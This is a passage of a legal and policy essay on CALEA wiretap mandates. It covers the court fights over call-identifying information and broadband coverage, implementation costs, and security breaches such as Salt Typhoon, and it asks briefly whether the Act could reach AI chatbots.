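The petitioners argued that call-identifying information meant only telephone numbers. The House committee's report mostly described it that way, and excluded tones that a caller uses to signal the recipient's equipment. The court replied that the same report said only that the information was "typically" the signals that identify numbers. The petitioners also relied on the 1986 pen register statute, which covered only numbers, and argued that it would make no sense to require carriers to build a capability that the surveillance laws did not let police use. The court found this argument interesting but insufficient, because CALEA neither refers to the older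 definitions nor copies them. The J-Standard's own definitions did not help the petitioners either, because an industry standard could not establish what Congress had intended.

The petitioners' last argument was that *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 decision on dialed numbers, created only a narrow exception to the Fourth Amendment, so CALEA could not require carriers to provide anything beyond those numbers without a wiretap order. The court saw no sign that Congress had built the distinction in *Smith* into CALEA's definition. It added that callers also voluntarily give the telephone company much of the other disputed information, which was the Supreme Court's reason in *Smith* for leaving dialed numbers unprotected.

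The wording of the Act also counted against the petitioners. Congress had used "telephone number" elsewhere in the Act but not in this definition, which covers "signaling" as well as dialing. The Act also bars police from using a pen register order alone to get a subscriber's location, and that rule would be pointless if call-identifying information never included location. But the court thought it equally clear that Congress had not required every feature on the list, and it found the definition ambiguous.

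#### Why the four punch-list items failed

The court vacated the four punch list items and sent them back to the FCC because the agency had not explained how the facts it found supported its choice, as administrative law requires. That requirement is separate from *Chevron*, and the court did not decide whether the FCC's reading was reasonable under *Chevron*.

The FCC never explained how the words in the definition could cover everything it applied them to. It called a call-waiting tone an "origin" and a party's return from hold a "temporary origin", and it used "termination" for busy signals, ringing tones and people dropping out of conference calls. The court considered this failure especially serious because Congress had given industry the leading role in writing standards and let the FCC step in only where a standard was deficient. The FCC had added to the J-Standard without identifying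 anything wrong with its definitions.

The court also rejected the FCC's cost reasoning for all four items. The FCC had not explained how it measured cost-effectiveness, and it had neither compared the features with other ways of getting the same information nor estimated the effect on residential telephone bills. The court asked why an increase of more than 45 per cent over the cost of the J-Standard was not exorbitant, and whether 90 per cent would have been. The FCC's lawyer replied, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

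The court's 45 per cent was too high for what the FCC had required, because the $414 million covered all nine requests, including the three the FCC had refused. The six it adopted came to $334 million, about 36 per cent of the J-Standard's cost, and the four before the court came to about 30 per cent. The court's error doesn't justify the FCC's decision, because the FCC had given no reason why any particular percentage was acceptable.

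Privacy was a ground for vacating only the dialed digit extraction requirement. The Act requires the FCC's rules to protect communications that police have no authority to intercept, and the court held that the FCC had not explained how its rule would do this. The FCC had rejected the alternatives largely because they would add expense or delay for police, but the court observed that any privacy protection burdens police to some extent. When the judges asked how the FCC had applied the privacy requirement, its lawyer spoke of "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The court did not decide whether police need a wiretap warrant to receive all the digits.

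David Sobel, a lawyer for the privacy groups, read the ruling more broadly. In *Privacy and Law Enforcement in the Digital Age*, Sobel (2001) wrote that the court had reversed the FCC for exceeding its authority and unlawfully intruding on privacy. The opinion's introduction gives him some support, since the court lists those complaints there and agrees with them on the four items. But its reasoning is narrower. The court wrote that the FCC could perhaps explain how the definition covered the features, which it would hardly have done if it had decided that the Act excluded them.

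#### Why tower locations and packet data survived

The court upheld the requirement to report tower locations because the FCC had reasonably interpreted an ambiguous definition and explained its reasoning. A mobile phone signals the nearest tower at the start and end of a call, so the tower's location fits the word "signaling" in the definition. The FCC had also reasoned that police could usually locate a landline from its number, so tower locations gave them roughly the information they already got from landlines. It had refused the New York City Police Department's request for more precise tracking, citing privacy. The Justice Department accepted that police need more than a pen register order to get the location.

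The packet-data requirement was a closer question. Everyone agreed that packet headers contain call-identifying information, but the carriers said they could not separate headers from messages, and the FBI said police equipment could do so. The D.C. Circuit let the FCC keep the requirement while TIA studied the problem. The court found that the FCC had properly considered privacy and that industry had accepted the cost by including the feature in its own standard.

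The FCC had written that police with only a pen register order might temporarily receive some content, though they could not use it in court. The D.C. Circuit said the FCC was mistaken if it thought the industry standard expanded police authority. Every capability in CALEA depends on a court order or other lawful authorisation, and nothing in the Act requires a carrier to hand over content that the order does not cover. The court's reasoning relied on the distinction between having a capability and activating it.

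The packets and the dialed digits do not seem to differ much in privacy, since in both cases the equipment could deliver content to police who were entitled only to addresses. The court treated them differently because the FCC had handled the problem differently for each, and because industry had agreed to one feature and opposed the other.

### The four items return

The Justice Department (2000) told the FCC that the commission's original decision was consistent with the Act. In April 2002 the FCC (2002) restored all four items and this time gave its reasons.

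The FCC first identified the fault in the J-Standard that it had previously failed to identify. It reasoned that a telephone number identifies the origin of a call but is not itself the origin. It redefined origin, direction, destination and termination as parties or places, so a call could have several origins and terminations, including points inside the network. When a suspect puts someone on hold, that person's connection ends at a switch, which has no telephone number. When she reaches a busy line, her connection ends at the equipment that generates the busy tone. Hold messages and busy signals therefore became call-identifying information. This answered the court's objection about the definition, although the new definitions are broad enough to cover many signals that a pen register on an old copper line would never have recorded.

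The FCC's answer on cost was weaker. It took "cost-effective" to mean the cheapest way of doing a particular task, and found no satisfactory alternative for any of the four capabilities. It would consider the burden on carriers, but it refused to reject a capability on a cost-benefit analysis alone, because Congress had already made that calculation when it set the requirements. It still did not say what cost would be too high. It did supply the missing estimate for customers. If carriers passed on the full $277 million for the four capabilities as a one-time charge, each wireless subscriber would pay about $1.45 and each residential landline customer about $1.20. The FCC expected the real cost to be lower, since the FBI was paying some manufacturers for the software and most carriers could wait for a routine upgrade.

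The FCC required carriers to be able to extract the digits a caller presses after a call connects, and to turn that feature on and off separately. It left to the courts whether a pen register order was enough to turn the feature on. This moved the privacy dispute from the design of the equipment to the order that activates it. If a woman enters her brother's number and her account number after her call connects, police receive both when the feature is on and neither when it is off.

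Carriers had to provide all six features by 30 June 2002, nine months after the original deadline. The FCC's rules still listed the same six in 2021, including the on-off switch for dialed digits.

### How many taps at once

Carriers also sued over the number of taps they had to support. CALEA requires the Attorney General to publish two capacity figures. The FBI (1996) explained that "actual" capacity is the number of simultaneous interceptions agencies might conduct in October 1998, and "maximum" capacity is the number they might conduct after that. In 1995, the FBI expressed both figures as percentages of each network's capacity. It revised its method after public comments and published final figures in March 1998.

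To get the figures, the FBI asked court clerks, police agencies and carriers for records of surveillance between January 1993 and March 1995. It counted all the wiretaps, pen registers and trap and trace devices running on the same day in each region, and multiplied the total by a growth factor. Two wiretaps and a pen register on one day counted as three simultaneous surveillances, even if nobody used the three telephones at the same moment. The FBI published one actual and one maximum figure for each region, without separating wiretaps from pen registers.

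In January 2002, the D.C. Circuit largely upheld the notice against the carriers' challenge in *US Telecom Ass'n v. Fed. Bureau of Investigation* (2002). The court interpreted CALEA to require the FBI to compensate carriers only for modifying systems that the carriers had identified as falling short of the FBI's needs, not systems they might add later. This reading limited the government's duty to pay for extra capacity or do without it.

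The court vacated the FBI's statement that five business days was a reasonable time for a carrier to expand its capacity towards the maximum after receiving a court order. It sent back the FBI's decisions to treat surveillance on the same day as simultaneous and to publish a single figure for all types of surveillance, because the FBI had not explained them adequately, but left both in force in the meantime.

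The FBI replied nearly two years later in the Federal Register (2003). It kept its method of counting and offered carriers a way to divide the published figures between wiretaps and devices that record only call-identifying information. It argued that the Act's measure is the number of interceptions agencies "may" conduct at once, and that any two tapped telephones may be in use at the same moment. It added that a pen register is in use for as long as it is installed.

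The argument works well for pen registers, but for wiretaps it describes the worst case. If police tap ten telephones and each is in use for an hour a day, all ten will almost never be in use at once, yet the FBI's method counts ten. The FBI's better reason was that some interception systems occupy equipment for the whole length of a court order, whether or not the suspect is talking, so a carrier with such a system would need capacity for all ten.

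## The extension to broadband and internet telephony

When Congress passed CALEA in 1994, most home internet users connected by dialing a number on their telephone line. The telephone company that carried the signal was a telecommunications carrier and had to make the line tappable. The online service at the other end, such as CompuServe, was exempt as an information service. Ten years later many households had broadband, a fast connection over a cable modem or a digital subscriber line (DSL), and one company often supplied both the line and the internet service. Some people also made telephone calls over broadband using voice over internet protocol (VoIP), which turns speech into packets of data. Congress had not amended CALEA to address these changes.

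CALEA's history suggested that it did not cover the internet. The FBI's first proposal, in the early 1990s, would have covered almost every provider of electronic communications, but its director, Louis Freeh, told Congress that it "was rejected out of hand". When a senator asked about the narrower bill that replaced it, Freeh confirmed that it left out "the Internet system" by design. The House committee listed internet service providers among the exempt companies. The FCC itself had once ruled, against the FBI's argument, that CALEA did not cover a company that used its own lines only to distribute an information service. The universities, companies and civil liberties groups that later went to court collected this history in the American Council on Education's *Brief for Petitioners* (2006).

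### The 2004 petition

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to declare that CALEA covered broadband access and VoIP. They said that providers without wiretap capabilities were already compromising surveillance. Their legal argument relied on the substantial replacement provision, a clause in CALEA's definition of a telecommunications carrier that the FCC had never used. The provision lets the FCC treat a company as a carrier if its service has taken over enough of what the local telephone network used to do.

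The agencies wanted an immediate ruling, but the FCC asked for public comment instead. The tentative conclusions it published at the same time largely favoured the agencies (FCC, 2004). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, objected that only Congress could expand CALEA in this way and that the Justice Department had not shown the existing arrangements to be inadequate.

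The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) then brought both services under the Act.

### Applying the substantial replacement provision

The provision requires the FCC to find three things:

1. The company provides a switching or transmission service for wire or electronic communications.
2. The service is "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service".
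3. Treating the company as a carrier is in the public interest.

Nobody disputed that broadband companies transmit data, but some commenters argued that "switching" meant what it had meant in 1994, when a telephone switch set up a dedicated circuit for each call. The FCC read the word to include routers and other equipment that directs packets to their destinations. This reading let the agency cover VoIP companies that own no lines, because they use servers or routers to connect their customers' calls.

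The argument over replacement was harder. Some commenters thought the provision required widespread use, so a cable modem service that had replaced dial-up in only one per cent of a town's households would not qualify. The FCC looked instead at what the service did for each subscriber. A service qualified if it took over a significant function of the old telephone service, however few people had bought it. The FCC identified local calling and access to other services, including the internet, as two such functions of the 1994 network. VoIP replaced local calling, and broadband replaced dial-up access.

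This reading fits the word "portion" reasonably well, since a service can have parts. It also makes the test easy to meet, because a new product can meet it on the day it goes on sale.

To judge the public interest, the FCC relied mainly on the factors the House committee had named: competition, new technology, and public safety and national security. It reasoned that covering every provider would not favour one over another. Companies had also kept building broadband networks in the year since the FCC announced its tentative view, so the prospect of regulation had evidently not deterred them. The petitioners complained that the FCC had ignored privacy and cost, and had never asked whether providers were failing to carry out surveillance orders. The FCC's record lends the last point some support, because many companies reported that they were already voluntarily giving police similar capabilities.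 The FCC used this to show that the burden would be light, but it also makes the need for a mandate less obvious.

The rule covers "interconnected" VoIP, meaning services that support live two-way conversation, require a broadband connection and internet-compatible equipment, and let users both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them. CALEA applies to all calls on such a service, including those between two internet users. The FCC had first proposed to cover only "managed" VoIP, but commenters convinced it that nobody could administer that distinction.

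Applying CALEA to broadband companies alone would not have been enough for police, because a company that only carries packets is unlikely to know that a suspect has forwarded her calls, set up a conference call or dialed more digits after connecting. Carriers and the FBI had already spent years fighting over these and other features.

### Splitting one service in two

The FCC still had to deal with CALEA's exemption for companies "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services". The statute defines an information service as offering a way to generate, store, process, retrieve or make available information "via telecommunications". Broadband access looks very much like a way to retrieve information. In 2002 the FCC had classified cable broadband as an information service under a nearly identical definition in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which covers telephone regulation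 generally.

The FCC answered that one service can be partly telecommunications and partly information. CALEA would apply to the part that transmits and switches data, and the exemption would protect the rest. The FCC saw an "irreconcilable tension" in reading the exemption broadly, because Congress had given it the power to add new services and that reading would exempt most of them. It also pointed out that the House committee had split voice mail in this way and had treated email similarly, so the Act covered sending a message but not storing it.

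The 2005 order therefore drew lines through the middle of some businesses.

| Service or function | Position under the 2005 order |
|---|---|
| The broadband connection itself, over cable, DSL, satellite, wireless or power lines | Subject to CALEA |
| VoIP that can call and receive calls from ordinary telephones | Subject to CALEA for all calls |
| VoIP with no link to the telephone network | Outside the order |
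| Email storage, web hosting and DNS lookup, which finds the numerical address behind a web address | Exempt, even if the broadband company provides them |
| Internet access that a hotel or café buys for its customers | The hotel or café is outside the order, but its supplier is subject to CALEA |
| A university's internal network | Exempt as a private network |
| The facilities that connect that network to the internet | Their provider is subject to CALEA |

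Because of the last row, universities feared that they would have to pay to rebuild campus networks. The order gave newly covered companies eighteen months to comply, and the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) confirmed 14 May 2007 as the deadline. Carriers generally bore the cost of newer equipment.

### American Council on Education v. FCC

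The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, led the challenge in the D.C. Circuit. Other petitioners included the American Civil Liberties Union, library associations and Sun Microsystems, a computer company. Their brief raised statutory and administrative procedure arguments but made no free speech claim. In June 2006 the court upheld the order two to one. DWT's *D.C. Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006), a law firm's note written four days later, reported that the result had surprised some observers.

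Sentelle (2006), in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote for the majority and addressed three arguments.

The petitioners' main argument was that broadband is an information service and so exempt from CALEA. They relied on *Brand X*, a 2005 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's decision to classify cable broadband solely as an information service under the 1996 Act. CALEA's definition of an information service is virtually identical to that Act's, so they argued that the same classification had to apply.

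Sentelle called this argument superficially attractive but thought it misread *Brand X*. The Supreme Court had found the 1996 Act ambiguous and, applying *Chevron*, accepted the FCC's reading as reasonable, without holding that broadband contains no telecommunications. The FCC could therefore adopt a different reasonable reading of a different statute.

He then had to show that the statutes differ enough to justify two readings. Under the 1996 Act, the test is whether a company *offers* a telecommunications service to its customers, and a customer who buys broadband may see only one product. CALEA's definition of a carrier covers companies "engaged in" transmission or switching, whatever they call their product. The 1996 Act has no counterpart to CALEA's substantial replacement provision. It also excludes information services altogether, whereas CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as"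 they provide them. Sentelle added that Congress had passed CALEA to help police, and the 1996 Act to promote competition and reduce regulation.

The petitioners replied that Congress had defined information services as something delivered "via telecommunications", so the transmission could not be separated from the service. Without saying that they were wrong, Sentelle wrote that the court could not set aside a reasonable reading in favour of an equally plausible or "even better" one.

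The court quickly rejected the VoIP argument. At oral argument the petitioners' lawyer conceded that they were disputing only the FCC's failure to choose a category for VoIP, not which category it belonged in. Sentelle answered that the FCC had chosen one by treating VoIP providers as carriers.

The third argument concerned private networks. A footnote in the order covered companies whose facilities "support" the connection between a private network and the internet, and the petitioners feared that the FCC would use that word to regulate entire campus networks. The court noted that the order expressly excluded private networks and said the petitioners could return to court if the FCC ever went further.

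#### Judge Edwards's dissent

Judge Harry Edwards, who had been openly hostile to the FCC at oral argument, called its explanation "utter gobbledygook" and thought the agency had forgotten "to read the words of the statute". Every information service reaches its customers via telecommunications, so he argued that if the FCC can separate out that part of each service and regulate it, the exemption protects nothing.

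The FCC had given email storage as an example of a service that was still exempt. Edwards wrote that, on the FCC's logic, email storage would lose its exemption. Storage considered apart from the line that carries the messages is no longer offered "via telecommunications", so it would fall outside the definition.

Edwards thought the substantial replacement provision still had a use under his reading, because the FCC could have applied it to VoIP, which replaces telephone service and which the FCC had never classified as an information service. He accepted that making broadband tappable might help the police, but in his view the FCC would have to ask Congress for that power. He doubted that Congress had implicitly given the FCC authority to put a whole new industry under CALEA.

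### Which reading fits the text better

Edwards overstated his case when he called the exemption "an empty set". The FCC's order covers companies that own the connection or that connect telephone calls. It does not cover a company that runs an email service from its own computers and owns no lines, which was CompuServe's position in 1994. That company's customers still reach their stored messages via telecommunications, whichever law governs the line, so a large part of the exemption survives.

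The voice mail example also supports the FCC more than Edwards acknowledged. A telephone company sells voice mail as one service, yet the House committee thought the Act covered one part of it and not another. So the committee, at least, did not regard a service as indivisible. The email example is weaker evidence because in 1994 the telephone company usually carried the message and a different company stored it, so there was no single service to split.

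On broadband, though, Edwards probably reads the text correctly. The definition of a carrier first describes the common carriers, then adds the companies that the FCC brings in under the substantial replacement provision, and then excludes information services. Because the exclusion comes last, it limits the FCC's additions. Section 103(b)(2) repeats the exemption without "insofar as". Sentelle was right that CALEA doesn't define carriers by what they offer, but the exemption depends on the definition of information services, which CALEA does define as an "offering". On the day it adopted the CALEA order, the FCC found in an order under the 1996 Act that DSL companies offer a single service in which transmission and information processing are inextricably combined. The line a DSL customer buys is therefore part of the offering of a capability to retrieve information.

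The FCC's claim of an irreconcilable tension is also weak, because the substantial replacement provision can apply to VoIP and to private carriage, in which a company sells transmission under individual contracts and not to the public at large. Sentelle rejected the private carriage reading because he thought it would nullify the preceding clause on common carriers. It would not, since the provision adds companies to that clause, which still covers the common carriers.

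The majority was still not wrong under the law it had to apply. *Chevron* required only that the FCC's reading be reasonable, and the words "insofar as" and the committee's voice mail example were enough to support that reading.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view may persuade them, but they no longer accept it merely because it is reasonable. Sentelle answered the petitioners' best argument by saying that a better reading of the statute would not be enough to win. A court facing the question for the first time could no longer give that answer.

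The 2005 order nonetheless remains in force. The Supreme Court wrote that it was not reopening earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, and that reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself enough to justify overruling them. *American Council on Education* is still precedent in the D.C. Circuit. Other federal appeals courts never had to follow it, and one of them could now interpret the exemption afresh in a suitable case.

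*Loper Bright* also preserved much of an agency's discretion where Congress has expressly granted it. The substantial replacement provision clearly grants discretion, because it applies "to the extent that the Commission finds" that a service is a replacement and that coverage is in the public interest. A court would still enforce the limits of those terms, but it should respect a reasoned finding within them. The exemption for information services contains no similar grant. Sentelle treated the FCC's express power to make findings as a reason to defer to its reading of the exemption too. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have to consider the two provisions separately, and the FCC's reasoning is most vulnerable on the exemption.

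In January 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. The rules would have stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, but the FCC could impose them only if broadband was a telecommunications service under the 1996 Act. Without deferring to the FCC, the court held that broadband companies offer only an information service, because they give customers at least the capability to retrieve information.

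The Sixth Circuit was not interpreting CALEA, and the 1996 Act lacks CALEA's substantial replacement provision and the words "insofar as". Its ruling also returned broadband to the category the FCC had chosen in 2005, so it does not directly contradict the CALEA order. But it strengthens Edwards's starting point. In *Brand X* the Supreme Court had said only that the FCC could reasonably class broadband as an information service. The Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service under the wording of the 1996 Act, and CALEA defines the term in almost the same words.

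The FCC noted in 2005 that any broadband company offering its service as a common carrier would fall under CALEA's ordinary definition, without relying on the substantial replacement provision. That route was open between 2015 and 2018, when the FCC classed broadband as a telecommunications service. The Sixth Circuit's ruling also closes it for most broadband companies, so their duty to make their networks tappable by police now depends on the reasoning that divided the D.C. Circuit in 2006.

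### Would CALEA reach an AI chatbot?

Suppose a company runs an AI chatbot on its own servers. A user's broadband company carries her questions to those servers and the model's answers back to her. Could the FCC treat the chatbot company as a telecommunications carrier?

An AI provider is not a telecommunications carrier under the ordinary definition, because it is one end of the conversation and does not transmit or switch communications for the public. Its servers pass requests among themselves, but so do a bank's, and that doesn't make the bank a carrier for its customers.

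The substantial replacement provision does not cover chatbot companies either. Even on the FCC's broad reading, "switching" means equipment that directs a customer's communications to their intended destinations, and the chatbot is the destination. The FCC also looked for a replacement of what the telephone network did, which was to connect calls and provide a path to other services. A chatbot does neither, even if some people may ask it questions that they would once have telephoned a friend or a librarian to ask. The FCC might well find that regulating the company would serve the public interest, but it cannot rely on that finding alone.

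The exemption for information services would apply in any case. A chatbot generates, processes and makes available information via telecommunications, which matches the definition almost word for word. The House committee did not want to limit the exemption to the services of 1994, and wrote that it meant to anticipate "the rapid development of advanced software", a passage the American Council on Education cited to the D.C. Circuit. Chatbots are a much easier case than broadband, because the 2006 dispute was about companies that undeniably moved other people's data. Even there, Judge Sentelle emphasised that the exemption remained in force.

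A harder case would be a voice assistant that also lets its user make and receive ordinary telephone calls. If it met the FCC's description of interconnected VoIP, CALEA would apply to the calling feature, and the company would have to make the calls tappable. The model that answers questions would stay outside the Act because of the words "insofar as." A developer that also sold broadband connections would be in a similar position.

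Even where CALEA applied, section 103 would not require a carrier to be able to shut down a service, and a wiretap is supposed to leave the service running. The FCC cannot add a shutdown duty by finding that a chatbot replaces local telephone service.

A duty to maintain a shutdown capability therefore needs its own statute, as the AI Kill Switch Act would provide. The broadband dispute suggests that if Congress wants an agency to extend the duty to new kinds of AI system later, it should expressly give the agency that power, as it did in CALEA's substantial replacement provision. Congress should also state whether an exemption limits that power, because under *Loper Bright* the courts will decide that question unless Congress settles it in the statute.

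## Cost, delay and security after the mandate took effect

More than eleven years after Congress passed CALEA, the FBI had spent about $450 million on implementing it, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). The FBI estimated that carriers had activated the wiretap software in 10 to 20 per cent of landline switches, about half of the mobile switches from before 1995 and 90 per cent of the newer mobile ones.

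### Where the $500 million went

Congress authorised $500 million in 1994 but appropriated none of it until September 1996. In March 1998, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that no carrier had modified any equipment under CALEA and that the FBI had made no payments. The FBI and the industry were still arguing over what a compliant switch had to do. About $397 million arrived in fiscal years 2000 and 2001, well after the original deadline of October 1998.

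The FBI then decided to pay manufacturers instead of reimbursing each carrier. It bought licences for wiretap software from Nortel, Lucent, Motorola, Siemens and others, and carriers could install the software free on switches of any age. The FBI got prices well below the manufacturers' first proposals, but the manufacturers would not give it adequate cost data, so the auditors never gave an opinion on whether the prices were reasonable.

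Software licences took 90 per cent of the fund. The Inspector General's audit of March 2008 lists $451.7 million for licences, $7.5 million for installing, switching on and testing the software, and $40.3 million that Congress took back in 2007, leaving $5,037.

Even with a software licence, a carrier had to install and activate the software before a switch could be tapped. One landline carrier told the auditors in 2006 that it had done this on none of its 1,900 older switches, and another said it had done so on one of its 290. Some carriers were waiting for the FBI to pay for the work. Under section 109, the older switches counted as compliant in the meantime, even if they could not carry out a CALEA wiretap.

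In 2005 the FBI agreed to pay two carriers $4.5 million to cover 1,825 switches, or about $2,500 each. At that price, the $40.3 million that Congress took back would have covered about 16,000 more, but other carriers might not have accepted it. One asked for $170 million, and the FBI broke off the talks. The auditors also doubted that landline switches were still worth the money, since 88 per cent of the wiretaps judges authorised in 2004 were for portable devices.

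All the figures for working switches are uncertain because CALEA does not require carriers to report them. The FBI based part of its estimate on extension requests. About 1,400 carriers had asked for more time in 2000 and only about 400 in 2004, so the FBI concluded that the other 1,000 had complied. The auditors pointed out that the 400 were not necessarily among the 1,400. The five landline carriers they interviewed said the software was running on 2,909 of their 5,420 switches, or 54 per cent, which is far above the FBI's national estimate. Those five may not have been typical, but neither the FBI nor the FCC had the data to tell.

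### What carriers and police paid

Carriers paid for newer equipment themselves. One mobile carrier told the auditors it had spent about $14 million, and another about $40 million. Two landline carriers reported costs of nearly $24,000 and over $33,000 a switch, roughly ten times what the FBI had agreed to pay. The auditors warned, however, that networks differ too much for a fair comparison. A VoIP company had agreed to pay an outside firm about $100,000, plus at least $14,000 a month and $2,000 for each tap. It also complained that programmers working on wiretaps could have been building features for customers.

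Carriers passed some of these costs on to the police. They charged an agency about $250 for an ordinary wiretap and about $2,200 for one with CALEA features. One carrier said that most of its charges covered overtime and its spending on hardware and software. Of the 82 agencies that told the auditors they used electronic surveillance, 31 said that carriers' charges limited the number of wiretaps they ran. Some agencies went back to ordinary wiretaps.

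In May 2006 the FCC ruled that carriers had to bear the cost of making newer equipment comply and could not recover it from police through wiretap fees. It also refused to create a national surcharge, partly because a surcharge would "provide little incentive for them to minimize their costs" (FCC 2006). Carriers with unregulated rates could still charge their own customers more.

The largest estimate came from experts working for universities, who calculated in 2005 that the broadband order would cost campuses at least $7 billion, about fourteen times what Congress had authorised for the whole Act. The figure covered only new switches and routers, not installation or the staff to run them. It assumed that the order applied to the networks inside each campus, so colleges would have to replace equipment throughout. But the order exempted private networks, and the D.C. Circuit relied on that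 exemption in 2006. The $7 billion was therefore the worst case the universities feared, and nobody went on to pay it.

### From October 1998 to May 2007

The FCC postponed the first deadline a month beforehand because no available equipment met the J-Standard, the industry's technical standard. The standard was only nine months old, and a carrier told the auditors that developing such software generally takes 18 to 24 months.

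| Equipment or features | Deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newer telephone switches | October 1998, moved to June 2000 | No available equipment met the J-Standard |
| Six punch-list features | September 2001, moved to June 2002 | The D.C. Circuit had sent four of them back to the FCC |
| Switches in the FBI's flexible deployment programme | June 2002, then June 2004, then June 2006 | Carriers could wait for routine software upgrades |
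| Broadband and interconnected VoIP | 14 May 2007 | The FCC refused to move it |

Under the flexible deployment programme, the FBI supported a carrier's request for more time if the carrier disclosed when it would upgrade each switch and did not delay upgrades in the areas that mattered most to police. The first round covered 10,784 switches, and the 2004 round covered 1,287. The FBI complained that carriers could delay by repeatedly asking for extensions. An industry representative replied, fairly, that the FBI itself had proposed the programme. The programme was also a sensible way to save money, since carriers could add the wiretap software during upgrades they had already planned.

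Some carriers had technical objections. SBC, a large telephone company, asked for an extension because it doubted that Siemens's wiretap software, which the FBI had tested with a small rural carrier, would work properly on its network. SBC also argued that making it accept the software would amount to dictating its network design, which CALEA forbids.

By March 2006 the Justice Department had never asked a court to enforce CALEA, so no carrier had paid the fine of up to $10,000 a day. An industry representative concluded that the department had never found a case in which it lost important evidence because of a carrier's failure. The FBI said it had nobody to sue because of the extensions and the unpaid work on older switches. State and local police said they did not bother to seek an order for a tap that they knew the carrier could not carry out, and one official said a hearing against a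 carrier would take three months to arrange.

Given these explanations, the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that police lost nothing. But in 2004 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI could not show how much slow implementation had harmed surveillance. The FBI later gave the auditors 57 examples of CALEA wiretaps, 23 of them unsuccessful. Sixteen of the failures involved push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service on mobile phones that carriers had launched without a wiretap function. None involved landlines, where implementation was furthest behind.

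There was even less evidence that the mandate was needed for the internet. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group that had opposed the packet-data feature, counted 12 orders for computer communications among the 1,442 wiretap orders that state and federal judges approved in 2003. VoIP providers told the Inspector General's auditors that they had received no wiretap requests, although three of the FBI's 23 failures involved VoIP.

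Part of the explanation may be that police do not apply for taps they expect to fail. The Justice Department also wanted to act before such problems became widespread. In an FBI survey of 120 officers, 53 per cent expected voice or text over the internet to be among the technologies that would most affect their surveillance within two years. The department's argument for building a capability early is reasonable, but it rests on a forecast.

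USTelecom, a trade association, asked the FCC to set the broadband deadline eighteen months after the agency's second order, issued in May 2006. The FCC refused and kept the existing deadline.

### How intruders can use a built-in wiretap

Carriers have a system that copies suspects' calls for the police. A dishonest employee could also use it to copy calls, and so could an intruder who took over its operator's account. Either could read the list of numbers under surveillance and warn the people on it. The callers would not notice the copying, because CALEA requires it to be unobtrusive.

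CALEA also made wiretapping more centralised. Previously, carrier staff and police had to be at the switch. By 2006, the Inspector General's auditors reported, carriers could set up every tap on a network remotely from one place. This saved a lot of time, but a single break-in at that place could expose far more customers.

Telephone switches were not always well protected to begin with. An article on Lawfare, a national security law website, describes a teenager who broke into a switch serving the airport at Worcester, Massachusetts. The switch did not check users' identity because its designers had assumed that only authorised people would reach it. He corrupted its data, which cut communication between the control tower and the main radio transmitter and closed the airport for six hours. He did not tap any calls, but the article argues that adding a wiretap function to a switch builds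 in a security breach.

From about August 2004 to March 2005, intruders used built-in interception functions to listen to roughly 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the system that operators use to manage lawful wiretaps, but an earlier upgrade had installed the underlying functions in its Ericsson switches. The intruders planted software in the switches that turned these functions on and sent copies of the calls to prepaid mobile phones. Ericsson found the software after Vodafone asked it to investigate undelivered text messages, and the Greek government made the affair public in February 2006.

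The Greek case shows that an interception function can be dangerous even when the carrier isn't using it. CALEA did not apply to the Greek network, so the case is evidence about the technology, not the American law.

### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the press reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says China sponsors, had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The FCC order *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (November 2025) says the group broke into at least eight companies and used publicly known weaknesses.

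The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies also confirmed that the hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*, the hackers collected real-time data on prominent politicians.

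The press reported more about the wiretap systems themselves. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote in October 2024 that the hackers might have had access for months or longer to the infrastructure companies use to answer wiretap requests, and it named Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The *Washington Post* reported that the hackers might have taken data from Verizon by reconfiguring its routers. The FCC cited these reports in a January 2025 ruling, which has the same title as its later order, but attributed the claims to the newspapers.

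The official statements confirm that the hackers reached information about court-ordered surveillance, but not that they used a carrier's wiretap function to listen to calls. The difference matters because someone who controls a carrier's routers can copy traffic without that function. The copied surveillance information could still be very damaging. If it included the numbers under surveillance, China could have learned which of its agents the FBI was watching.

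### Matt Blaze and the case for the police

Matt Blaze, a professor of computer science and law at Georgetown University, testified at the House Oversight Committee's *Salt Typhoon* (2025) hearing on 2 April 2025 at the minority party's invitation. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said that CALEA had made the hack possible and that new technology had since given hackers more to attack. In a passage Alec Muffett quotes on his website, Blaze called wiretap interfaces in every switch "effectively an open invitation to foreign adversaries". Almost every American depends on these networks, and few will ever be investigated.

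Blaze asked Congress, at a minimum, to require rigorous, continuing security tests and to make carriers keep wiretap functions off where nobody is using them. The tests would fill a gap, because the industry's safe harbor covers whether a tap works, and the FCC's procedures mainly cover staff and records. Turning the functions off would give intruders fewer ready-made taps, but it would not have stopped the intruders in Greece, who turned on functions that Vodafone was not using. Removing the software from switches that do not need it would be safer, but police could not then start a tap there quickly.

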